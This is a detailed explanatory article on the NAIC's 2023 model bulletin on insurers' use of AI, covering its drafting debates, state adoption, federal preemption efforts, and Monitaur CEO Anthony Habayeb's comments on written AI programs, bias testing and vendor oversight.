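# Anthony Habayeb on the NAIC model bulletin on insurers' use of artificial intelligence

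## The bulletin, its adoption by states, and Habayeb's part in the debate

The Model Bulletin on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Systems by Insurers is a template notice in which US state insurance regulators set out how they expect insurers to govern artificial intelligence (AI). The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body through which those regulators draft common standards, adopted it on December 4, 2023. Insurers use AI to set prices, decide whom to cover, handle claims and look for fraud. Under the bulletin, each insurer should keep a written program for controlling that use. Anthony Habayeb, chief executive of Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, commented on the draft in 2023 and has since advised insurers on how to meet the final version.

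### What a model bulletin is

States do most of the insurance regulation in the United States. Congress confirmed that arrangement in the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, and each state has its own insurance department and statutes. The chief regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the NAIC, which cannot make law for any state. In announcing the vote on the bulletin, the NAIC (2023) described its work as setting standards, conducting peer reviews and coordinating oversight.

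The model bulletin that the NAIC (2023) adopted is a template, with blanks for the department's name and the date, and brackets where a state cites its own statutes. It binds nobody until a department issues it. According to *In the Big Top Spotlight*, an account of the drafting by the law firm Carlton Fields, Kathleen Birrane, the Maryland commissioner who chaired the drafting committee, reminded those at the final meeting that this was an interpretive bulletin, not a regulation or a model law, and that individual states would need to consider it for adoption.

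Even in a state that issues it, the bulletin adds no statute. The regulators rest their expectations on five kinds of law:

- Unfair trade practices acts define and prohibit unfair or deceptive conduct.
- Claims settlement acts set standards for investigating and resolving claims.
- Corporate governance disclosure acts require insurers to report on how they govern themselves.
- Rating laws for property and casualty insurance forbid rates that are excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory.
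- Market conduct laws give departments the framework for examining how insurers treat consumers.

These laws apply however an insurer reaches a decision, so a pricing model that discriminates unfairly is unlawful whether or not the state has issued the bulletin. The NAIC followed the same idea in defining "adverse consumer outcome", which covers only decisions that harm a consumer in a way that existing insurance standards forbid.

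The bulletin has practical force mostly through examinations. Regulators warn that they may ask about an insurer's AI whether or not the insurer has a written program, a power they already had. Critics think this is too little. Consumer advocates called the NAIC's effort "devoid of any guidance", according to the headline of InsuranceNewsNet's *Switching Sides*. The article adds that the bulletin makes no rules for insurers and does not address proxy discrimination, the use of a neutral-looking factor that stands in for a protected trait such as race.

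The document has four sections. Section 1 gives the background and the legal authority, and section 2 defines the terms. The main guidance is in section 3, which describes the written program, including its treatment of outside vendors. Section 4 describes the information and documents a department may request from insurers in an investigation or examination.

### From principles to adoption

The NAIC set up a working group on big data and AI in 2019, and in August 2020 its members adopted AI principles calling for fairness and ethical use, accountability, compliance with the law, transparency, and safe, secure and robust systems. The working group began surveying insurers in 2021. The NAIC's background page *Artificial Intelligence* reports that 88% of 193 auto insurers used AI or machine learning, planned to use it or planned to explore it, as did 70% of 194 home insurers and 58% of 161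 life insurers. *Advancing AI in Insurance* (2025), a summary by the advisory organization AAIS of a webinar it hosted, reports that Mary Block, a Vermont insurance regulator, put actual use in auto insurance at about 20%.

Regulators from 15 states wrote the bulletin in 2023. They presented a first draft on June 29, released a version for public comment on July 17, and took comments until September 5. The NAIC (2023) published 24 submissions together. Ten came from trade associations, five from state regulators and three from consumer representatives. Another three came from individual firms: Monitaur, the health insurer Oscar Health and the consultancy Risk & Regulatory Consulting.

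On October 13 the NAIC (2023) released a revised draft that dropped "Algorithms" and "Predictive Models" from the title. A second comment period ran to November 6. According to the NAIC, the changes over the whole process were significant: more attention to outcomes, definitions closer to those of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and new language on vendor contracts and testing.

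The last argument was over the word "bias". Carlton Fields reports that North Dakota's commissioner, Jon Godfread, wanted to replace it with "unfair discrimination", the insurance-law term for treating consumers differently in ways the law forbids. Iowa's Doug Ommen doubted that everyone would understand that phrase the same way, and Colorado's Michael Conway suggested "statistical bias" instead. The committee kept "bias" and made one change, clarifying that insurers would audit vendors only where their contracts gave them the right to. The committee adopted the bulletin on December 1, and the full membership adopted it three days later.

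### Which states have issued it

The NAIC's (2026) map of state action, in its May 1, 2026 version, lists 25 adopting jurisdictions (24 states and the District of Columbia). Alaska was the first, on February 1, 2024, and 21 of the 25 acted that year. The most recent was Hawaii, on December 10, 2025. Departments used different instruments, including an administrative letter in Virginia, a "technical assistance advisory" in Washington State, and a commissioner's memorandum in Hawaii. The NAIC cautions that the map records action on the topic and does not certify that a state's version contains every element of the model.

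Other counts differ slightly. Selarnick and McKeon (2025), in *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin*, wrote that 24 states had adopted the bulletin by May 2025, and Hilton (2025), in *Regulators split as NAIC group weighs AI rules for insurers*, gave the same number that October. According to the NAIC's dates, 23 states and the District of Columbia had adopted it at both times, so both counts probably include the District as a state. Hawaii has since adopted the bulletin, bringing the total to 24 states plus the District.

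None of the four most populous states has adopted the bulletin. The NAIC separately lists California, New York and Texas, along with Colorado, as states with their own rules or guidance for insurers. Florida is on neither list, although its commissioner was chairing the NAIC's technology committee in March 2026.

On June 30, 2022, almost eighteen months before the NAIC vote, California's insurance department issued a bulletin about allegations of racial bias and unfair discrimination in marketing, rating, underwriting and claims. Colorado chose a regulation on governance and risk management, which binds insurers in a way that a bulletin does not. It took effect on November 13, 2023, three weeks before the NAIC adopted its model, and was amended in October 2025. Conway, Colorado's commissioner, was then a vice-chair of the committee writing the NAIC bulletin, so his state's absence from the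 list probably doesn't reflect a lack of interest. New York sent insurers its own circular letter on July 11, 2024.

States that adopt the bulletin may also want more than it provides. Connecticut issued it in February 2024, and in December 2026 Rodriguez (2026), in *Connecticut proposes ongoing testing of AI in underwriting and claims*, reported a proposal there that would also require insurers to have mechanisms to halt unauthorized AI actions. In autumn 2025, Hilton found regulators nationally split into two camps over whether to go on to a model law, which would bind insurers wherever a legislature enacted it.

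### Federal attempts to override state AI law

No federal measure has so far displaced these bulletins. Shana Oppenheim of the NAIC briefed regulators on the federal attempts in March 2026, and the briefing is included in the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee March 25, 2026, Minutes* (2026). In the summer of 2025, the Trump administration urged Congress to impose a temporary moratorium on certain state AI laws, but Congress declined. Executive Order 14365, issued in December 2025, directed the Justice Department to set up an AI litigation task force and told agencies to consider whether they could use discretionary funding to discourage some kinds of state regulation. On March 20, 2026, the White House published a nonbinding framework recommending that Congress pre-empt state AI laws that impose undue burdens.

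Congress had still not acted by June. Rozen and Shepardson (2026) reported in *US House Lawmakers Release Draft Bill to Prohibit State AI Rules* that a bipartisan draft would stop states from regulating the development of AI. Two weeks later, Levy (2026) wrote in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* that Congress was stalled and the states were increasingly active.

A federal law along these lines might leave most of the bulletin in place. The White House framework would let states keep enforcing laws of general applicability, which seem to include unfair trade practices acts, and it favors existing sector regulators over a new federal one. The guidance on how insurers build models is more exposed, because both the framework and the House draft would bar states from regulating AI development. This could matter in practice because the NAIC's surveys found that auto and home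 insurers mostly developed their pricing and underwriting models in-house. It is unclear whether such a ban would cover an insurer's own pricing model.

### Habayeb's interest and his statements

Habayeb has written opinion pieces for the trade magazine Carrier Management, including one on California's 2022 bulletin. In another, he says he started Monitaur in 2019 because he thought people would trust AI more if companies governed and checked it properly. Monitaur does business with insurers, reinsurers, data providers and AI vendors, so Habayeb gains when regulators persuade insurers to invest in governance, and also if insurers then demand it of their suppliers. Monitaur has given presentations to the NAIC and state insurance departments since 2020.

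His main statements on the bulletin and its use are these:

- On September 5, 2023 he and Andrew Clark, Monitaur's chief technology officer, sent the NAIC a comment letter on the July draft. It is their own text, and the only one of the four statements that works through the bulletin's wording section by section.
- In February 2025 AAIS published its report of the webinar in which he appeared with Block. This is the host's summary, with some direct quotations from him.
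- On March 24, 2026 he spoke on a panel before the NAIC's working group with Scott Kosnoff of the law firm Faegre Drinker. The NAIC minutes paraphrase the discussion and credit many of the points to both speakers together.
- In 2026 he also wrote a first-person post, Monitaur's *NAIC AI Systems Evaluation Tool Pilot*, about a trial in which 12 states are putting a common set of AI questions to insurers. Monitaur's *AI Governance Newsletter* (2026) named him as its author that April.

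The post on the pilot ends by pitching Monitaur's platform as built "to map directly to these expectations". In a later post, *The NAIC AI Evaluation Tool Pilot Closes Next Month* (August 2026), Monitaur urges insurers more strongly to prepare. That post has no named author, so it is evidence of the firm's marketing rather than of Habayeb's views.

In the 2023 letter, Habayeb and Clark wrote that the draft struck "a delicate balance between creating new requirements and leveraging existing laws" and found the right point between broad principles and overly prescriptive rules. Because formal governance of models was new to the insurance industry, they asked regulators to allow reasonable time to put the requirements in place. They expected the effort to produce "better AI, not just regulatory compliance".

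Habayeb and Clark said expressly that they were offering no opinion on whether the bulletin was lawful or enforceable, and they entered "No comments" under section 1, where the regulators set out their legal authority. They refer to "new requirements", while the NAIC presents the bulletin as guidance on laws that insurers already had to obey. Their assessment therefore leaves open whether a department could enforce anything in the bulletin beyond those laws.

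Trade groups with nothing to sell in this market were also fairly warm, so commercial interest alone does not explain the praise. The National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies thought the draft could achieve the committee's goals while finding common ground with industry. The American Council of Life Insurers said the draft "primarily meets" its aim, but objected to the detail on vendors. Among the technology companies, the InsurTech Coalition, a group of young insurance technology firms that would have to bear the cost, dissented most sharply. It argued that the regulators had put documentation ahead of results, and that examining AI without first finding a problem would create a "regulatory double standard" for firms that rely on technology.

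The NAIC moved partway toward the dissenters on that first complaint when it shifted the text toward outcomes. Habayeb and Clark approved of the July version, before the NAIC rewrote the passages on testing and vendors, so their approval does not necessarily apply to the text that the states later issued.

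## The written AI program: what the bulletin expects and what Habayeb wanted changed

In the July 2023 draft, regulators "encouraged" insurers to keep a written program for their use of AI. By October they had changed the word to "expected", and the NAIC kept that word in the text it adopted. The regulators wrote that they did not aim to prescribe specific practices, as Cole, Fier and Marzen note in *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (2026). But an insurer will probably find the lack of a program harder to explain to an examiner than it would have under the July wording.

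The program, which the regulators call an AIS Program (for "AI Systems"), covers AI that makes or supports decisions in regulated insurance practices. It is meant to reduce the risk of adverse consumer outcomes.

### What goes into the program

Senior management sets the insurer's AI strategy, runs the program and answers for it to the board or a board committee. Under the July draft, the board or a committee would also have adopted the program. In the NAIC's file of comments, the American Council of Life Insurers (ACLI) objected that board approval would slow work in a fast-changing area, and the National Association of Mutual Insurance Companies (NAMIC) thought it could be intrusive. The regulators dropped that step.

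An insurer can set up the program separately or make it part of its existing company-wide risk management system. It can also draw on a published framework, such as the one from NIST. The program should cover each AI system from design to retirement, in every part of the business from marketing to claims. It should also include a way to tell affected consumers that AI is in use. Cole and colleagues think the regulators gave too little direction on these notices and suggest supplying sample language.

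On governance, the regulators ask insurers to consider who has authority over AI decisions, how staff report problems upward, how the company will document that it followed its own rules, and how it will train people. The list for risk controls is more technical and includes an approval process for building or buying AI, checks on the origin and quality of data, an inventory of predictive models, and assessments of whether others can interpret and reproduce a model's results. The regulators also say every program should address internal audit, but they give it no section of its own.

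Validation means checking that a model works beyond the data its developers trained it on. One method in the bulletin is to measure performance on data the model has not seen and compare it with performance after launch. Another is to compare the model's output with expert review. A model that estimates repair costs might do well on old claims and then get worse as parts become more expensive. The regulators call this decay "model drift" and include it in what an insurer should assess.

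They set no testing schedule and no limit on how far performance may slip. Cole and colleagues propose that future bulletins recommend a frequency, such as quarterly or annually, along with baseline tests for fairness, accuracy and drift. In March 2026, Connecticut's commissioner, Josh Hershman, asked two PwC consultants about fixed thresholds for deviations in performance, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee* (2026). Ilana Golbin Blumenfeld replied that uniform thresholds are hard to apply across such different uses. Her colleague Scott Froseth described a model that scored 90% in a test and whose errors turned out to come from how people had labeled the data.

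### Matching controls to risk

How much of this an insurer should do for a given system depends on its own assessment of the risk to consumers. The regulators list five factors:

1. What kind of decision the AI makes, informs or supports.
2. What type of harm consumers could suffer, and how severe it could be.
3. How far humans take part in the final decision.
4. How transparent and explainable the outcome is to the consumer.
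5. How much the insurer relies on data, models and systems from third parties.

They give no weights or scores, so two insurers could rate the same tool differently. They also define the degree of potential harm as the severity of the economic impact. That definition works for an inflated premium, but it is less clear how a health insurer should rate a tool that delays someone's treatment.

Habayeb and Clark wrote in 2023 that the draft "under-utilized" the word "commensurate". They wanted the level of risk to determine how much evidence an insurer collects and how often it validates and reviews a system. They compared a model that automates underwriting with a vendor's AI tool for improving grammar. The underwriting model can leave someone without coverage, perhaps with no human review and no explanation the applicant can understand, so it needs strong controls on nearly every factor. The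 only factor that stands out for the grammar tool is its reliance on a vendor. Unless employees use it for something like letters denying claims, it may not support a regulated decision and would then fall outside the program.

They mentioned two ways to set risk levels, prescribing them in law, as the European Union's AI Act does, or letting companies document their own methods, but did not insist on either. The NAIC chose self-assessment, which is more flexible but lets the company paying for the controls decide how many it needs, at least until an examiner reviews its assessment.

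Habayeb and Clark also asked the regulators to keep the phrase "made, informed, or supported", because a system can be high-risk even when a person makes the final decision. For example, if an underwriter nearly always follows a model's scores when deciding on applicants, an error in a score does about as much damage as it would in a fully automatic system. NAMIC instead proposed limiting the term "algorithm" to processes with no human in the decision-making loop, or else removing the term.

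The final text keeps the phrase and treats human involvement as one of the five factors. This seems the better choice. Scott Kosnoff, the lawyer on the March 2026 panel with Habayeb, warned there of "human drift", in which people get stressed or complacent, cut corners and come to rely too much on the machine's recommendations.

### The letter's requests and the adopted wording

The NAIC's October 2023 redline marks changes to the July draft, so readers can trace the letter's main requests on the program through to the final text.

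| Habayeb and Clark's request | July 2023 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| More use of "commensurate" | Ties the program to the insurer's assessment of risk | Keeps this and adds that controls should match both the risk and the severity of harm |
| A definition of "model" from Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56 | None | None, though it defines "predictive model" |
| Named stages in a system's life cycle | "All phases", without names | Eight named stages, from design to retirement |
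| Methods to detect "performance issues, outliers, and/or Biases" as well as errors | Mentions errors and unfair discrimination | Adds "performance issues, outliers" but keeps "unfair discrimination" |
| An independent second line of defense in place of committees | Committee from "all" disciplines; also mentions "lines of defense" | Committees as one example, from "appropriate" disciplines; still mentions "lines of defense" |

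The closest match is "performance issues, outliers", which appears in the same sentence and position that Habayeb and Clark proposed. The regulators evidently did take wording from letters. NAMIC asked them to add that "proprietary and trade secret information must be protected", and the final text has exactly those words. The Monitaur letter may well be the source of the phrase about outliers, but the match doesn't prove it, and the redline includes no attributions.

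The evidence that Habayeb and Clark influenced the bulletin is weaker for the life cycle. They proposed six stages, adapted from a standard process for data-mining projects, that run from "business understanding" to deployment. Missouri's insurance department also submitted a list of six stages. The regulators used neither list, and their own continues past deployment to monitoring, updating and retirement.

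The actuarial standard's definition of "model" would have covered many older statistical and financial models, because it describes a model as a simplified representation of real-world relationships, with an input, a processing step and a result. The NAIC's "predictive model" is narrower, since it refers to finding patterns in historic data to predict outcomes. Habayeb and Clark also wanted to remove "algorithm" or define it as a set of computational rules for solving a problem. The regulators kept the term and defined it in a fairly similar way.

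The NAIC's (2023) published list of commenters on the October draft does not include Monitaur, so there is no second letter showing what Habayeb and Clark thought of these changes.

### Committees and independent review

Habayeb and Clark's biggest disagreement with the July draft was over committees. They wrote that "decisions by committee" was not proving "hugely successful or scalable". They preferred three lines of defense, in which the people who build or use a model are the first line, an independent risk function checks their work, and internal audit checks both.

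The independent function would be responsible for model risk management and separate from the organization that develops the models. It would employ experienced, well-paid people with backgrounds in fields such as actuarial work and data science. They would validate AI systems at intervals based on risk, check the documentation against company policy, and have an incentive to find problems. Habayeb and Clark still saw a use for cross-functional teams in setting policy and corporate guidance.

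They offered no data on how committees perform, but the concern is plausible. A committee drawn from several departments has limited time, and some of its members may come from the units that want a model approved. NAMIC disliked the committee for a different reason. It found the idea overly prescriptive and suggested that one person with authority over AI compliance might work better.

By March 2026 the emphasis had apparently shifted. According to the NAIC minutes, Habayeb and Kosnoff stressed cross-functional governance as a way to align business, technology, risk and compliance staff and make them jointly accountable. The minutes also attribute to both men the view that insurers cannot govern systems they cannot see, and that mature programs get people thinking critically about possible harms. Because the minutes paraphrase the two men without separating them, it is hard to know how much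 came from Habayeb.

When Miguel Romero of the NAIC asked how insurers should deal with operational, financial and consumer risks, Habayeb recommended first triaging AI systems by how serious their consequences could be. High-risk systems would then get controls for particular dangers, such as bias. Kosnoff described a form that his firm had developed with clients, on which staff tell the governance committee whom a proposed use of AI might affect. Habayeb responded that the committee could not reasonably review everything, so triage had to come first.

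These positions are mostly consistent. In 2023 Habayeb accepted cross-functional teams for policy but doubted that committees could handle individual decisions at scale. He still doubted it in 2026, and triage is a way to keep the committee's caseload manageable. The PwC consultants' remarks the next day partly support his concern about scale. Froseth said fully centralized governance may struggle to keep up with demand, while leaving it to business units can make oversight inconsistent.

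But triage does not provide independence. A team that rates the risk of a system it wants can rate it low, and nobody outside the team may look further. The 2023 proposal addressed this with an independent risk function, but the minutes do not record Habayeb raising that function again. Cost may be part of the reason. He told Mary Block, the Vermont regulator, that large organizations tend to have more full-time staff for governance and that the burden is heavier for regional and smaller insurers. Those companies would find it especially hard to afford a separate team of well-paid validators.

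The adopted bulletin leaves the choice to the insurer, which could follow Habayeb and Clark's 2023 proposal in full or run everything through a committee.

### The dispute over bias

The July draft defined "bias" as differential treatment that favors or disfavors a person, group or attribute. NAMIC argued that this describes insurance itself. Insurers charge people different prices because their risks differ, and the law forbids only unfair discrimination, which means classifications that do not reflect risk and classifications by protected traits such as race, even where those traits predict losses. Taken literally, an instruction to minimize bias would require insurers to do less of what rating laws allow. Both NAMIC and the ACLI wanted the regulators to use only the term "unfair discrimination".

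Consumer representatives thought the draft asked for too little. Those who focus on health told the NAIC that the draft ignored proxy discrimination. They added that treating everyone the same can also be unfair, and gave the example of pulse oximeters, which can overstate blood oxygen in Black patients. An insurer that applied one cutoff to everyone's readings could turn down Black patients who were as ill as the white patients it approved.

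The Center for Economic Justice, led by Birny Birnbaum, sent a full alternative bulletin that would have expected written governance procedures and required testing in all consumer-facing uses of AI. Its test starts from an ordinary regression and adds a protected trait:

y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + b₃X₃ + b₄C₁ + e

Here y is the insurance outcome, the X terms are the insurer's predictors, C₁ is the protected trait (in this case race), and e is what the model leaves unexplained. Each b measures how much its variable contributes. The insurer runs the regression without C₁ and then with it. If a predictor loses 75% or more of its predictive power when race is added, it was mostly a proxy for race, and the insurer may not use it. For example, the insurer could not use credit history if its coefficient fell from 0.40 to 0.08, a drop of 80%, but could still use it if the coefficient fell only to 0.30.

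A model could pass this test and still produce unequal results. Birnbaum's proposal would not have treated that as a violation, but it would have expected insurers to change the model if they could remove at least 80% of the disparity while losing no more than 10% of the model's predictive power.

Most insurers do not ask customers their race, and a sentence in the July draft cited the shortage of demographic data as an obstacle to testing. Colorado's commissioner, Michael Conway, asked the NAIC to delete that sentence. He pointed out that auto insurers already record gender, and that statistical methods can infer race from names and addresses. His department had tried one such method on life insurance applications. He wanted the bulletin to say that regulators expect testing, or at least to acknowledge that some states might require it.

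Habayeb and Clark's position was closer to Conway's than to the trade groups'. They called the definition of bias "technically valuable" because it recognized differential treatment. They agreed that insurers often lack key data but said accepted statistical methods existed despite this. They wanted statistical bias evaluations to be a consistent expectation, like other checks on data and models, even though regulators had not settled what counts as fair. Unlike Birnbaum, they did not propose a set method or threshold.

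The argument for this is that an insurer can't judge whether a difference is fair until it knows the difference exists. But this only partly answers NAMIC's objection. A test might show that young drivers pay more under a model, which can be lawful, and the insurer could not decide from the result alone whether to change anything. NAMIC also warned that testing for bias could expose insurers to legal liability. That risk is probably greater when a company has a record of disparities but no agreed standard for judging them.

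The regulators compromised on bias. They deleted its definition and the sentence about demographic data, but kept "bias analysis and minimization" in the list of data practices that an insurer's controls should address. They "encourage" methods for finding bias and potential unfair discrimination, a weaker word than the "expected" they apply to the program as a whole.

That did not satisfy NAMIC. Hilton (2023) reported in *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'* that Lindsey Klarkowski, NAMIC's director of data science and AI policy, argued just before adoption that the word still set up a standard "not tethered to the bulletin's governing laws". Birnbaum, usually on the other side, also suggested switching to "unfair discrimination", but the committee decided against it. Ommen was inclined to remove "bias" altogether, and Iowa abstained in the committee's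 vote.

As critics say, the final text does not address proxy discrimination by name. It refers insurers to the NAIC's 2020 principles, which do mention it, but the bulletin's own summary of those principles leaves it out. Birrane, who chaired the drafting committee, later told InsuranceNewsNet that regulators fundamentally disagreed about the concept and would not have adopted a bulletin that addressed it. She described the bulletin as a next step rather than the last word.

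### How many insurers test for bias

The best figures come from health insurance, because the NAIC did not ask auto, home and life insurers about testing in the same detail in its earlier surveys. Humphreys (2025), in *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis*, reported that 86 of 93 health insurers, or 92%, were using AI, planning to use it or exploring it. The NAIC (2025) put current use at 84% in its press release. Cole and colleagues apply the 84% to the wider group that includes insurers planning to use AI or exploring it, so the published figures do not quite agree. Comparisons with the earlier surveys are also rough, because the NAIC counted some traditional statistical models as AI in the health and life surveys but excluded them from the auto and home surveys.

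Fifty-nine health insurers told regulators that they checked their modeling data for bias, and 25 said they did not. When it came to bias in the outcomes of their algorithms, 63 said they checked and 21 said they did not. *Tracking The Evolution Of AI Insurance Regulation In 2025*, a summary by the law firm Fenwick, reports that nearly one-third do not regularly test for bias or discrimination, which fits the figure for data better than the one for outcomes.

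Only 32 of the insurers used statistical methods to infer protected traits, about half the number that said they tested outcomes for bias. Some may have had race data from medical or administrative records and not needed to infer it. Others may have run tests that could not detect racial disparities.

The survey supports Habayeb and Clark's claim that workable methods exist fairly well, since insurers named several standard fairness measures and ways of inferring race. It also gives some support to Birnbaum's argument that governance was necessary but not sufficient. According to the NAIC's release, nearly 92% of the health insurers had governance principles modeled on the NAIC's own, a noticeably higher share than tested for bias. The survey was conducted only once and relied on the companies' own answers, so it can't show whether the bulletin led any insurer to start testing.

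The same disagreement came up when regulators considered a model law in August 2025. According to the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2025), Lucy Culp of the Leukemia & Lymphoma Society said she was concerned about how much self-governance varied, especially in testing for bias, and Colorado again favored quantitative testing of outcomes. NAMIC, the ACLI and other trade groups replied that existing laws were enough and a model law was premature.

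## Outside vendors: who must answer for AI that an insurer buys

An insurer answers for its decisions about customers even when a vendor supplied the data or software behind them. In the adopted bulletin, the NAIC applies the same legal standards "regardless of the tools and methods Insurers use" and extends insurers' AI programs to vendors' systems. If a home insurer wrongly rejects an applicant because a vendor's property score was faulty, the insurer must answer to the regulator itself. It might still recover some of its losses from the vendor under their contract.

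"Third party" means any organization, other than the insurer, that supplies AI-related services, data or other resources. In comments published by the NAIC (2023), the ACLI asked regulators to exclude an insurer's affiliates and subsidiaries from the definition. They didn't, so a data company with the same parent as the insurer seems to count as a third party.

### What the contract should contain

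The regulators cut back the contract terms considerably between July and December 2023.

| Subject | July 2023 draft | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor's own governance | Vendor keeps an AIS Program to the standard expected of the insurer | Dropped |
| Audits | Insurer may audit the vendor and also receives reports from qualified auditors | Audit rights, auditors' reports, or both |
| Regulators' inquiries | Vendor cooperates with inquiries and with the insurer's regulators | Vendor cooperates with the insurer on inquiries |

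The adopted terms also apply only "where appropriate and available". The July draft was already somewhat flexible, since insurers were to set vendor standards "as appropriate". "Available" is new, and it probably matters most to small companies, because an insurer can now explain that a vendor doesn't offer a term.

In July the regulators also wanted an insurer's due diligence, the checking it does before it buys, to cover a vendor's AI governance and risk management as well as its systems. The final text mentions only the vendor and its data or systems. An insurer could still look into the vendor's governance, and it would be hard to justify not doing so for a high-risk system.

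### One program for built and bought systems

Habayeb and Clark thought the vendor section "could be eliminated or simplified". They wanted each insurer to have a single program with a clear internal owner, and to apply the same risk-based controls to systems whether it builds or buys them. A vendor's underwriting model would need the same quality of evidence as an in-house one.

The main advantage of holding insurers responsible for AI they buy is that they can't escape scrutiny by outsourcing. If bought models faced easier checks, an insurer with a doubtful pricing model would have a reason to replace it with an equally doubtful one from a vendor.

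Evidence can be harder to get from a vendor than from an insurer's own developers. The developers can show a reviewer the training data and the code, but a vendor may treat both as trade secrets. A single program would establish what the insurer needs to know but would not give it a way to get that information. Contract terms are one of the few ways it can.

The regulators kept a separate section on vendors, though they put the systems an insurer buys and the ones it builds in the same program. Reliance on third parties is one of the five risk factors, so an insurer might rate a bought model as riskier than an identical one it built itself. That seems reasonable if the insurer can see less of how the bought model works.

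Habayeb and Clark also wrote of placing vendors "under the same regulatory purview". This could mean that insurers should include vendors in their programs, which fits the rest of the letter, or that regulators should supervise vendors directly. Habayeb's interest in vendors' responsibilities probably predates the NAIC draft, since he had earlier titled a Carrier Management opinion piece "Regulatory Interest in Big Data, AI More Than a Carrier Problem".

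### The comparison with banking

Habayeb and Clark drew their main evidence from banking. They argued that SR 11-7, guidance on model risk, had made banks apply the same controls to vendors' models as to their own. Vendors then had to "build and prove governance" to win banks as customers, and Habayeb and Clark expected insurance vendors to respond in the same way.

They attributed SR 11-7 to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. It is a Federal Reserve letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011). The mistake is mostly one of labeling, because the two agencies wrote the guidance together and the OCC (2011) issued it as Bulletin 2011-12.

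The 2011 guidance did support their point about equal treatment. Banks were to apply the same principles to vendor products as to in-house models, with some changes to the process:

1. The bank requires the vendor to explain the model's design and intended use, and to provide test results and a clear account of its limitations.
2. If the bank can't see the code, it relies more on sensitivity analysis (changing the inputs to see how the output moves) and benchmarking (comparing the results with those of another model or data source).
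3. The bank monitors the model against its own outcomes.
4. The bank plans for losing the vendor, and keeps as much knowledge of the model in-house as it can.

However, these instructions had their own section. The banking precedent therefore gives little support for deleting the part of the bulletin that deals with vendors, though it does support holding vendors' models to the same standard.

Habayeb and Clark offered no data on how vendors had responded. Their account is plausible, since vendors that wanted to sell to banks had an obvious reason to prepare the documents every bank would ask for. It is harder to say how much of the change came from SR 11-7 and how much from banks' own caution about losing money on bad models.

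On April 17, 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced SR 11-7, and the OCC rescinded its own version the same day. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the guidance sets no enforceable standards, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. The guidance does not cover generative AI or agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks with some independence).

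The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* still applies its principles to vendors' models, even when the vendor withholds code or data. But the agencies now call understanding and monitoring a vendor's model "sound practice". They no longer say that banks should require evidence from the vendor, and the vendor section has no advice on contingency plans. Habayeb and Clark could not have known this in 2023, and vendors may well keep supplying what banks have come to expect, but the guidance is now a weaker example for their argument.

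### Whether small insurers can bargain

Insurers' doubts about the vendor terms were mainly practical. Lawson, Hopkins and Wang reported in *NAIC Considers Use of and Reliance on Third-Party AI Systems* that groups representing small and mid-size insurers told the committee in August 2023 that these insurers had little leverage over vendors' contracts.

In the letters in the NAIC file, the ACLI pointed out that many vendors serve several industries and hold no insurance license, so they might refuse terms that put them under insurance regulators' oversight. It wanted to replace all four terms with a commitment to cooperate with regulators' inquiries. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade group for retirement products, worried that only one or two vendors would accept the terms. It suggested that a vendor could give confidential information directly to the regulator, or certify that it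 met an industry standard.

The InsurTech Coalition, whose members were small, found it "difficult to imagine negotiating with Amazon or Alphabet" over whether their AI governance met an insurer's standards. The coalition added that these standards might differ from state to state.

Consumer representatives wanted regulators as well as insurers to have the right to audit vendors. They thought it might work even better to bar insurers from using any model or data that the vendor refused to show the regulator. Insurers would then remain liable for violations and could negotiate with vendors over who paid the penalties.

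The single-program proposal doesn't answer these objections, because Habayeb and Clark relied on vendors changing in response to demand. If that worked in banking, it was because the demand was fairly uniform. The Federal Reserve addressed the 2011 guidance to all the banking organizations it supervised, with allowances for size, and the OCC gave national banks the same guidance. A small bank could then benefit from documents that a vendor had prepared for a large one.

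Insurance has some of the same conditions. A company that sells scores only to insurers can't easily ignore what they want, and once it has prepared an audit report for a national carrier, it can send the same report to a regional one with little extra work. Insurers have much less influence over a general cloud or AI company, which may earn very little from insurance. Vendors also have reason to resist because half the states have not issued the bulletin and the contract terms are worded with qualifications. So the banking comparison probably applies to specialist vendors and only slightly to Amazon or Alphabet.

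There is some evidence that insurers have more power than they suggest. Erica Everson of the Automotive Education & Policy Institute told regulators in February 2026 that, during a merger investigation around 2003, a vendor of auto claims software had described insurers as economically powerful. She said insurers had also paid vendors $500,000 to $600,000 to develop software for them, according to the NAIC minutes. The example is old, and a company seeking approval for a merger has a reason to emphasize its customers' strength. It also concerns insurers that could pay for custom software, which many small ones can't.

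At the March 2026 panel, Habayeb and Kosnoff said insurers were increasingly pressing vendors to show credible governance, especially for high-risk systems. The 2023 letter predicted this, but the minutes include no figures and don't separate large insurers from small ones.

Habayeb had already discussed smaller companies in the 2025 webinar. According to AAIS's summary, reliance on vendors was one of the largest obstacles for small carriers, which often can't build their own systems, and he advised them to manage those relationships. That advice is sensible, but the summary includes nothing on what to do when a vendor says no.

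### The proposed vendor registry

Regulators have meanwhile looked for a way to oversee vendors directly. Lawson and her colleagues noted in 2023 that the committee was considering whether it could regulate vendors through insurers or would need to license them separately. The current proposal is a registry, a lighter requirement than licensing.

The first version, the NAIC's *Risk-Based Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2025), covered pricing, underwriting, claims, marketing, fraud detection and utilization review (deciding whether a medical treatment is necessary). A vendor would have had to register with state insurance departments, describe its governance and agree to give regulators access to its data and models.

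Twenty-three interested parties sent comments, and many opposed compulsory registration. *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* (2026), from the life insurers' group ACLI, argued that a compulsory framework was unnecessary, partly because the model bulletin already gave useful guidance on vendors. In 2023 the ACLI had tried to remove most of that guidance from a stricter version of the bulletin.

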